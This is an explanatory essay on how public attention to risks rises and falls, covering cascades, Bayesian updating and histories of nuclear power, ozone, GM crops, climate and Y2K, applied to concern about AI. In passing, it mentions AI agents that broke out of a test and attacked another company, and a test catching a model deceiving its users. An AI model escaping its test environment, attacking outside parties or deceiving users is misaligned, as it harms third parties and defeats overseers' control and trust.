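*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, describes newspapers, courts, legislatures and charities as public arenas that can each carry only so many problems at once. A newspaper has limited pages, for example, and a legislature has limited days. Far more problems exist than can fit, and the ones that get in tend to be dramatic and new, and to suit the interests of powerful groups. The people who run each arena also watch the others, so a problem that gets into one has a better chance of getting into the others.

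A subject can therefore get more news coverage because a competing subject has faded, much as the invented voter came to name AI once prices eased. If so, its gain should match losses for other subjects, and the obvious check is to count their coverage too.

An issue can take a long time to move from one arena to another. According to Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, two local newspapers covered the toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, extensively for two years before The New York Times reported it and it became a national story. Anyone who used the national coverage to date the evidence would have dated it two years too late.

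### Focusing events

A **focusing event** is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland stressed that the public and policymakers learn of such events at almost the same time, so officials lose their usual head start. Once the event is in the news, groups that already wanted a change in policy present it as proof, and their opponents try to play it down. Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that what followed depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event.

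The history of AIDS coverage shows that an event can raise attention while revealing little. Rogers and colleagues counted 6,694 stories in three newspapers and on three television networks from June 1981, when the first scientific account of the disease appeared, to December 1988. The six outlets ran 59 of these stories in the first 23 months. Then, in May 1983, an editorial in a leading medical journal made a new but incorrect claim, suggesting that routine household contact might spread the disease. The outlets ran 62 stories in June alone.

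The biggest change came in the summer of 1985, when news broke that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS and a school controversy began over Ryan White, a 13-year-old in Indiana who also had it. The outlets had averaged 14 stories a month before July 1985, and they averaged 143 from then on. Stories about Hudson and White accounted for only a small part of the increase. Doctors had already diagnosed more than 10,000 other Americans, so one more case added almost no evidence about how dangerous the disease was. Doctors had also known since early 1983 that infected blood could transmit it, so the public's alarm in 1985 was justified but would also have been justified two years earlier.

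Coverage of AIDS then rose again instead of fading as Downs's cycle would suggest. The rise came in 1987, when a federal health official recommended widespread blood testing and a dispute over privacy followed. Rogers and colleagues divided the coverage into 13 narrower topics, such as children with AIDS and public figures with AIDS, and found that these rose and fell at different times while the total stayed fairly high. Attention to "AI" could be sustained in the same way, with concern about job losses, deepfakes and hacking peaking at different times, and a single count would make these look like one continuous concern.

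### Availability and informational cascades

In a cascade, each person who joins makes the next more likely to join. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described one kind in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. As people repeat a vivid case, more of them can recall it and more believe the danger is common. Reporters then look for similar cases, which make the danger even easier to recall. People who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists or companies that publicise cases to start the process.

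An availability cascade can make a danger seem more common without any change in how often it happens. If a newspaper used to run one story a month about a type of accident and now runs ten, it may just have started looking for those accidents. Readers can test this by checking whether an official count of all such accidents also rose.

In an **informational cascade**, people copy others' judgements instead of using their own information. The lawn signs about the dam spread this way. To illustrate the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, suppose the dam is sound, and each resident privately inspects it and reaches the right conclusion two times in three. The residents then announce their verdicts one after another, each having heard the earlier ones.

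The first two residents each go by their own inspection. If they agree, the third should join them even if their own inspection pointed the other way, because two inspections outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that. The chance that the first two are both right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two residents start again. As a result, one town in five becomes unanimously convinced that a sound dam is unsafe. If all 100 residents had written down their own findings before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

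The town's agreement rests on only two inspections, so one credible engineer with a public report can reverse it. In polls, private worry rises along with public talk, as it also does when people learn something. The best evidence of an informational cascade is the reasons people give when researchers ask why they are worried. Most residents will cite other people's worry or the same one or two sources.

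### Preference cascades

In a **preference cascade**, people voice a view they already held once enough others voice it, so nobody has to change their mind. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how sensitive such a process can be, using the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot. The same arithmetic applies to people deciding whether to voice a view.

Suppose 100 residents are all privately worried about the dam. Each has a threshold, the number of people who must speak before that resident will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one resident at each. The resident with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

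Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person speaks and nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and every resident of both towns holds the same private belief about the dam, but newspapers would report a revolt in the first town and a single complainer in the second. If a visitor then complained aloud in the second town, there would be two speakers, so the two people with thresholds of 2 would join in, and everyone else would follow. The visitor would seem very persuasive, even though nobody's belief about the dam had changed.

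The preference cascade explains only why the residents spoke up that week. How much their agreement tells us about the dam still depends on how many of them had looked at it. An anonymous poll taken before the surge would distinguish this from an informational cascade, in which few people are worried beforehand, because it would have found the residents already worried.

The same social pressure can produce false agreement, when people claim a worry they don't have because silence looks bad. Kuran and Sunstein called this a reputational cascade. In that case, people would report less worry in an anonymous poll than they express in public.

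### Comparing the mechanisms with learning

Learning from new evidence can also be sudden or gradual. One alarming test result can change minds in a day, while a series of small studies can take ten years to do it.

| Mechanism | When attention rises | How fast | How it fades | What it shares with real learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real learning | After a new fact becomes public | Fast or slow | Coverage fades, but belief stays changed | |
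| Issue-attention cycle | Often long after experts were alarmed | Fast | Gradually, as costs become clear | The event that starts it may be new evidence |
| Agenda-setting | Soon after coverage rises | Over days or weeks | After coverage moves on | New facts also reach most people through the news |
| Competition for room | When a rival issue fades | Fast if the rival goes suddenly | When a new rival arrives | A discovery may happen to come at the same time |
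| Focusing event | Immediately after the event | Very fast | Within weeks or months, unless groups keep it going | Timing and speed are the same if the event was informative |
| Availability cascade | After repeated vivid cases | Slow, then faster | When new cases stop appearing | Private worry rises, as it does if cases really are increasing |
| Informational cascade | After a few visible people act | Fast | Can reverse suddenly on small news | Private worry rises along with public talk |
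| Preference cascade | After a few people speak | Very fast | Slowly, because people already held the view | New facts can also prompt people to speak |

How fast attention rises is a poor guide to whether new evidence caused it, since learning can be fast and so can most of the other mechanisms. Whether attention fades is not a much better guide. Rogers and colleagues point out that news coverage of an issue stops when nothing new is happening, whether or not anyone has solved the problem, so coverage of a real discovery fades too. Once it has faded, public concern is more informative than coverage. People who have learned that a dam is leaking should still say so when a pollster asks a year later, even if they have stopped writing to the newspaper about it.

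## How much a new fact should change a belief

Even when a new fact raises concern, the increase can be much larger or smaller than the fact justifies. Bayes's rule, from probability theory, provides a standard for how far a fact should move a belief. It combines how likely someone already thought a claim was with how much more or less likely the new fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

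### Bayes's rule in odds

The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The **likelihood ratio** of an observation is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A resident of the town below the dam thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam is unsafe. One spring, a wet patch appears on the dam's face. If patches like this appear in a given year on 30% of unsafe dams and 10% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 3. This triples the resident's odds that the dam is unsafe from 1/9 to 3/9, which is a probability of 25%, so the dam is still probably sound.

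A year without a patch is evidence too. It happens to 70% of unsafe dams and 90% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 7/9, so the resident's belief that the dam is unsafe should fall from 10% to about 8%.

### Counting one fact several times

Now five newspapers accurately report the patch. A reader who treats the reports as five independent facts multiplies the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total. Odds of 1 to 9 become 27 to 1, so the reader is 96% sure the dam is unsafe when the evidence supports 25%.

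The correct multiplier for the second report is how much more probable that report is if the dam is unsafe than if it is safe, given that the first has already appeared. If the other papers would have copied the story either way, the multiplier is 1. A second reporter who walks out to the dam and sees the same leak adds some evidence, because the first may have mistaken a shadow for a leak, but a second, unrelated defect would add much more. Similarly, a laboratory test of an AI model that turns up in a company report, then in news stories and a congressional hearing, is still only one test.

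Editors also choose which facts people hear about. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* argues that news coverage favours striking events over trends and averages, so readers can collect true examples and end up with a worse picture of the world. If a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, it will give dangerous advice in about 10 of them at a rate of one per million, and in about 30 at a rate of three per million. A newspaper that wants one example will find it at either rate, so the story has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 between the two rates.

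### Events that people expected

Before the spring, the resident could have worked out that there was a 12% chance of seeing a patch and raising the estimate to 25%, and an 88% chance of seeing none and lowering it to about 8%. The average of those two future estimates, weighted by their chances, is 10%, which is what the resident already believed. The same is true of anyone who follows Bayes's rule, so someone who expects to be more worried on average next year should be more worried now.

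The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to AI risk in a May 2023 essay. One consequence is that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that the probability they give a claim will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith worried that people would make large changes more often than this allows, by becoming alarmed at each new AI model even though they had fully expected the models to improve.

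In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. The model turns out to be as capable as they expected, but seeing it in action moves their estimate to 50%. If that is the right reaction, their earlier estimate was too low and should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the reaction may be wrong. Carlsmith notes that someone with a phobia of flying can predict being terrified on the plane, and that this is no reason to think the plane is more likely to crash.

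People can reasonably expect to grow more worried as evidence comes in. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will pass a sign only if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. The 80% chance of this two-point rise balances the 20% chance of an eight-point fall to zero. The missing sign alone would not explain a jump to 50%.

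A forecast that comes true supports the forecaster's theory only to the extent that rival theories made the outcome less likely. Suppose people who fear AI gave a 95% chance that models would improve greatly by 2026, and people who expect AI to go well gave 90%. The improvement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which would raise a 10% belief that the first group is right to 10.5%. Carlsmith, who is worried about AI himself, complains that some fellow worriers say they make no firm predictions, then take credit for predicting whatever looks bad afterwards.

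Dramatic events often change a belief less than people suppose if the belief already allowed for them. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone split evenly between two theories, one putting the chance of a lab-leak pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. The person's overall estimate is about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would raise it to 27.5%, and proof that it didn't would lower it to about 20%.

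Uneventful periods are weak evidence for the same reason. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares a theory that each new weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that it carries none. If the two theories start out equally likely, three shipments without a strike only lower the probability of the first to 48.5%. People who point out that earlier warnings about AI came to nothing have some evidence on their side, but not much if those warnings were of a small chance each year.

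Alexander allows for exceptions. An event can justify a large change in belief if it shows that the old theory left something out, or if people had thought the event nearly impossible. For AI, it is hard to find out what people had thought. Before some AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, few people had written down a probability that this would happen.

### Arguments without new facts

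Bayes's rule assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. Nobody has, so a good argument can rightly change a belief without any new fact about the world.

Carlsmith's own estimate is an example. Carlsmith's report on AI risk gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, the implied risk if such systems did arrive. Soon after publishing, Carlsmith realised that 8% was far too low for a world containing machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith then decided that 5% was too low, although the 5% and 65% figures had both been in the report from the start.

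A change like this is close to late recognition, but in a poll it can look exactly like fashion. One way to tell them apart is to ask people to explain the argument. Someone who has worked through it should be able to say which step changed their mind and what would change it back. Even so, people who hear only one side's arguments will tend to move towards that side, since a capable advocate can argue persuasively for most positions.

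### Testing beliefs without knowing the evidence

Outsiders rarely know what news a person has seen, let alone its likelihood ratio. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that requires neither piece of information. It relies on the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

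The test uses two quantities, movement and uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief. Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is the probability a person assigns to the claim. Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero when the person is sure either way. For a Bayesian, someone who follows Bayes's rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the news is about.

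For example, before the first of two fair coin tosses, the chance of getting two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| First coin | Second coin | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads | Tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails | Heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails | Tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed. Some algebra shows that the two are equal on average for any Bayesian. When a belief goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (q−p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)], which simplifies to (2p−1)(p−q). A Bayesian's expected next belief is the present one, so p−q averages zero. Since p is fixed, the whole expression also averages zero.

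Someone's belief in an AI catastrophe might rise from 10% to 40% after an alarming story, fall back to 10% when the story fades, and then rise and fall the same way once more. The four changes of 0.3 give a movement of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. Uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at both the start and the end, so the movement has not reduced it.

Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a Bayesian who starts at 10% has an expected movement of at most 0.09. Their movement can therefore reach 0.36 at most a quarter of the time, because if it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 0.09.

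That is grounds for suspicion, but one time in four isn't rare enough to show that this person reasoned badly. For a single series of beliefs starting at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's cut-off at the usual 5% significance level is a movement of 1.64, which would take 19 swings of 30 points to pass.

The test is more powerful when it combines many people and questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, so the excess movement seems to be partly a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% too much when very small bets were excluded.

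People may overreact to new facts because they give too little weight to what they believed before. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that such a person's beliefs reflect the most recent signals and never settle down. Concern about AI that rose and fell with each week's headlines would fit that description.

### Weak and strong evidence

People also misjudge the new fact itself, reading too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. In the first experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024), 500 people saw a card from one of two decks. One deck had more spades, and the other had the same surplus of diamonds. Participants knew the exact numbers and estimated how likely the card was to have come from each deck. Some decks were almost evenly mixed, so the card was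 very weak evidence. In others, about 95% of the cards were of one suit, so the card was strong evidence.

Nearly everyone adjusted their beliefs in the right direction. But they treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as only about two-thirds as strong, with strength measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They went from overestimating the evidence to underestimating it when 64% of a deck was one suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to these answers shows roughly how large the errors would be for someone who starts at 10%.

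| True likelihood ratio | Treated as about | Belief should become | Belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 25% | 22% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 69% | 46% |

The small error in the first row builds up over repeated updates. Ten independent facts of that strength, taken one at a time, should raise a 10% belief to 22%, but this curve raises it to 33%.

Augenblick and colleagues think that people usually know which way a fact should move their beliefs but only roughly how strong it is, so they guess that its strength is somewhere in the middle. Basketball fans estimating a team's chances made the same mistake, overreacting to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket matters little, and underreacting to baskets in the fourth. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues also let people pay to see cards, and the participants bought too many weak signals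 and too few strong ones.

Other studies complicate this pattern. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the present state of things and overreacted when forecasting what would happen next. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that surveys of economic forecasts mostly show overreaction, especially over longer horizons. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports overreaction in every condition of its experiment, including one that used plain urns instead of stories.

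Most public questions about AI risk are long-range forecasts, so these results suggest that people will tend to overreact to new evidence about them. But the results come from settings where it was clear which way the evidence pointed, and with AI it often isn't. A test that catches a model deceiving its users may show that models are dangerous, or that testing works. The card experiment also suggests that the public could overreact to a stream of minor AI stories and, in the same month, underreact to one strong technical result.

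### What polls cannot test

The movement test needs probabilities that people state for a definite event, so it can't be run on Gallup's polling of Americans about AI, which measures the share of people who give each answer. The "more harm than good" share fell and then climbed almost all the way back. That looks like movement without learning, but the test can't confirm it.

An average can hide changes in individual beliefs. If half the public goes from 10% to 40% and the other half from 40% to 10%, the average stays at 25% although everyone has changed their mind. A poll can also exaggerate a change. Suppose most people call themselves "concerned" once they put a risk above 20%, and most now put it at 19%. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.15 takes them to 21%, and the "concerned" go from a small minority to a large majority.

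A proper test would ask the same people for the same probability many times. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement across all the series of answers is at least 3. If people start at 10%, that takes at least 33 complete series, and usually more. The test would also have to correct for careless answers, which add movement. If a person's true belief stays at 10% but their answers typically miss it by 5 points, each change between surveys adds 0.005 on average. Eighteen changes add 0.09, which is the total movement a Bayesian starting at 10% should expect.

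Passing the test wouldn't prove that people had followed the evidence. Someone who ignores a report can pass, because their beliefs look like those of a person who never received it. The test also doesn't apply to salience, which is a weight and not a probability, so someone can care most about AI in June, grocery prices in July and AI again in August without breaking any rule.

### When a small change justifies a lot of attention

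Attention can also jump for good reason when belief has barely moved. Suppose repairing the dam would cost $2 million and certainly prevent a flood that would cost $20 million. Counting only money, the repair is worth it if the chance of a flood is above 10%. If a town's estimate rises from 9% to 11%, which takes a fact with a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, the town should go from doing nothing to repairing the dam. A rise from 2% to 4% or from 30% to 32% shouldn't change the decision, because the repair still isn't worth it in the first case and already was in the second.

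Alexander thinks the origin of COVID-19 matters less than people assume, mainly because anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a 27.5% risk of a pandemic per decade should probably ban it at 20% too. The origin matters only to someone whose threshold for a ban lies between those two figures.

Investigating a risk is usually justified at a much lower probability than acting on it. If a reliable inspection of the dam costs $50,000 and the town would repair any fault it revealed, the inspection is worth paying for once the chance of a flood exceeds about 0.3%. A risk can therefore deserve hearings and research long before it deserves a ban. In *A failure, but not of prediction*, Alexander (2020) criticised the many journalists who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, waited for proof of a disaster when a modest chance of one already justified preparing.

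A dramatic event may also change what people can do together. Alexander's example is the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hollywood insiders learned little from them about abuse in their industry, but people who wanted action became convinced that others would now join them. This raised the benefit of speaking up, as in a preference cascade, so more people did.

Thresholds can be used to excuse any surge, so we should check how large a surge they could explain. If residents' thresholds for demanding repairs were spread evenly between 1% and 50%, a rise in everyone's belief from 9% to 11% would push only about 4% of them past their thresholds. A much larger surge would need a bigger change in belief, many people with nearly the same threshold, or people responding to one another. A legislature can change course after a smaller shift in belief, because a bill that is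 one vote short needs only one member to cross a threshold.

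## What earlier technologies show

The town's dam is hypothetical, so we can stipulate whether it is sound, but finding out how dangerous a real technology is can take decades. Nuclear power, ozone depletion, genetic engineering, global warming and the year 2000 computer problem all alarmed the public in the second half of the twentieth century. Enough time has passed to compare the date of each alarm with the dates of the facts behind it, and to see how much of the danger was real.

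### Nuclear power

Most Americans were at ease with nuclear power when it was new. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, cites a February 1956 poll in which 69% had "no fear" of a plant in their community and 20% were concerned. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. The laboratory had done the work for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe.

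In the early 1960s residents helped stop three planned nuclear plants, one in New York City and two in California. Later in the decade critics objected to the warm water that plants released, and then to the small amounts of radiation they gave off in normal operation. In the early 1970s there was a dispute over whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown. Walker cites an estimate that print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400% between 1972 and 1976.

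The share of Americans willing to have a nuclear plant in their community fell from 58% in 1971 to 28% in 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, reports that in October 1978 the pollster Harris found 35% in favour of a local plant and 56% against. If these polls are roughly comparable, 23 points of the 30-point fall came before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979.

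Some of the accident's effect on public opinion wore off. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points in Harris polls. The lead shrank to 1 point just afterwards, recovered to 19 by August and stood at 12 in January 1980. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points. The industry was already in trouble before the accident. Utilities had cancelled forty reactor orders in the previous four years, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. Walker attributes much of the slump to expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity.

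Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, explain why worry about nuclear power spread around 1970 and not in 1957 by pointing to the technology's public image and who was in charge of it. In the 1950s nuclear power was supposed to make electricity "too cheap to meter", and decisions were made by a small group of officials, legislators and companies who shared that hope, an arrangement political scientists call a policy monopoly. An NRC history of nuclear regulation acknowledges that the AEC put most of its attention and resources into weapons and promotion. Once nuclear power's image worsened, opponents could take their case to courts, Congress and state ballots. Baumgartner and Jones call the result "subsystem collapse", which, as quoted in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, happens when groups unfriendly to an industry gain a role in making policy about it. In 1974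 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to a separate regulator.

William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced the same change through television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They looked for frames, the central ideas that tell an audience what a subject is about. For years, coverage almost always framed nuclear power as progress, and when a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in October 1966, it hardly made the news. By 1979 journalists had other frames to use. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* says they interpreted the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, as a story of unaccountable companies and runaway technology. The two accidents were not equal, since the Pennsylvania reactor was much larger and many people living nearby fled, but the 1966 accident would probably have received more coverage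 if it had happened in 1979.

Part of the alarm over nuclear power was a response to a growing hazard. Utilities ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, then 68 in the next three years. Designs reached 1,100 megawatts while operators had experience only with units of 200 megawatts or less. Other parts conflicted with facts that anyone could look up. In 1975, 39% of Americans believed that a failure at a plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion, although only about 3% of the uranium in reactor fuel was the explosive kind and a uranium bomb needed 80% or more. In 1978, a group of students and a group of League of Women Voters members in Oregon both ranked nuclear power as the greatest current danger of death among thirty sources of risk, ahead of smoking and cars.

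A pro-nuclear account from the Hoover Institution criticizes opponents for citing death tolls from published accident studies without the tiny probabilities attached to them. Cohen and Lichter report in *Nuclear Power* that most scientific experts continued to support the technology. But Three Mile Island showed that the accident probabilities were in doubt.

A 1975 government study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American power reactors had run for roughly 400 years in total, so the study implied about a 2% chance of at least one meltdown in that time. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been about 33%. A meltdown was therefore about 17 times as likely under the higher rate, which is strong evidence from a single event. People could not have applied that figure with confidence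 in 1979, because engineers only established in the 1980s how much of the core had melted. People did know in 1979 that the containment building had held, which was evidence that a meltdown need not be a catastrophe.

Most later studies found no clear rise in cancer around Three Mile Island, though a team from the University of North Carolina disputed this. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, was far worse. The reactor had no containment building like Three Mile Island's, and the accident soon killed 31 workers. In the 1990s, doctors detected about 1,800 cases of thyroid cancer among children in the region. Walker concludes that the industry's supporters had underestimated the risk of a major accident at an American plant, while its critics had overstated the likely consequences.

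### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up into the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but newspapers took up the story within months, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The response was quick, probably because the danger came from a household object that people could easily replace.

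Then the evidence seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. By 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4%. Attention had moved elsewhere by then, which would have looked like a sensible response to better science.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1970s. Scientists could have discovered this years earlier if they had been looking for it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). American satellites had recorded the low values, but the software flagged them as probable errors. The 1974 theory had not predicted a hole over Antarctica, because it left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

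Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production of CFCs. The American Institute of Physics credits the agreement to strong public interest in the ozone hole over Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was still uncertain. Both accounts could be true, since voters worried about the hole could have pushed governments to negotiate even if the diplomats didn't discuss it.

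Measurements from aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine was responsible. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. With the treaty in place, a United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone over Antarctica would recover by about 2066.

### Recombinant DNA and modified crops

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. They paused certain experiments in 1974, and the next year, at a meeting in Asilomar, California, they asked for government oversight of their own work. Attention came before any harm, from the people who knew most about the research. Their motives were mixed, because they also feared that Congress would pass a stricter law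 if they did nothing. As the work went on without the feared outbreaks, the government relaxed its rules within a few years. The pause was still a sensible precaution, because it was brief and nobody yet knew whether the danger was real.

Modified crops drew much less attention at first. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, collected 767 articles on the subject from the New York Times and the Washington Post, from the first mention in 1978 through 2004. For most of the 1990s the two newspapers together ran fewer than 20 a year, although regulators were approving the first modified tomato and crops that make their own pesticide. Coverage peaked in 2000, at 155 articles.

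The peak came from StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed because it might cause allergies in people. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups had taco shells tested, found StarLink in them, and searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive. Kraft Foods recalled the shells within days. That December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that StarLink was getting into human food. The peak came three years after the agency learned this because the public didn't know.

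The test was good evidence that the rules for keeping the maize separate had failed, but it provided little evidence about whether the maize was dangerous. Government scientists later tested the blood of 28 people who reported reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused an allergy in any of them. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that eating modified crops was riskier than eating ordinary ones.

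Even in 2000 the subject got about as many articles as food poisoning. Nisbet and Huge argue that early decisions had confined it to specialised agencies and technical language, so business reporters wrote 32% of the articles in 2000–2002 and political reporters only 12%. Human stem cell research, which political reporters covered heavily, got nearly 500 articles in the two papers in 2001. But the causation may be reversed, since editors send political reporters to a story once politicians are fighting over it.

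Europeans had access to the same studies and reacted far more strongly. From 1998 the European Union in effect stopped approving modified crops for several years. Nisbet and Huge point out that European governments had included consumer, labour and environmental groups in their decisions from the start. Britain's mad cow disease crisis had also damaged trust in food regulators. Whatever the right mix of causes, the facts about the crops can't explain why the two continents reacted differently.

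### Global warming from 1988 to 1992

By the end of the 1970s most climate scientists expected carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to warm the planet. A National Academy panel estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would raise temperatures by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 1981 the greenhouse effect reached the front page of the New York Times, and 38% of American adults said they had heard of it. Coverage had begun to fall by 1984, even though evidence had continued to accumulate. Ancient ice showed that temperature and carbon dioxide had risen and fallen together, and 1980, 1981 and 1983 were hotter than any earlier year on record.

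James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, testified to Congress in November 1987 and got little attention. He told a senator's staff that the hearing might have gone better in hot weather, and they arranged the next one for June. On 23 June 1988, during record heat and a severe drought, Hansen told senators "with 99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming that year as in 1987. Meadows (1988) wrote a week after the hearing that the sudden interest had surprised people who had worried about the greenhouse effect for years. Within months Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush had taken up the subject, as The New World's *The heatwave that first hit home* recounts.

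Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, calls the summer of 1988 a "social scare" and argues that the public heeds scientists' warnings mainly when they coincide with a dramatic event. Americans reacted to that summer's drought, which was weak evidence of a changing climate, while scientists had been watching a whole series of summers. Hansen explained the point on breakfast television with two large dice, an ordinary one for the old climate and a loaded one for the new. If two faces of the ordinary die and four faces of the loaded one mean a hot summer, a single hot summer favours the loaded die with a likelihood ratio of 2. Seven hot summers in ten would give a ratio of 2⁷ × (½)³ = 16.

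By 1992 Ungar judged that global warming had lost its standing as a "celebrity" problem, though the American Institute of Physics notes that coverage settled well above its level in the early 1980s. Meanwhile the problem grew, as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 352 parts per million in 1988 to more than 356 in 1992. Global emissions rose only slightly in those four years, partly because the Soviet economy was collapsing, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so even level emissions add to it. The warming that Hansen predicted for the early 2000s later occurred.

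### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, many early programs stored a year as two digits. In 1999 such a program would find the age of an account opened in 1995 by subtracting 95 from 99 and get 4. In 2000 it would subtract 95 from 00 and get −95. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most of the public alarm came in the last three years of the century. Much of that lag was reasonable, because companies expected to replace their old programs long before 2000, and a repair in 1975 would usually have been wasted. But many of the programs lasted much longer than anyone had planned.

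The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs. Very little then went wrong. One American spy satellite system failed for several days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

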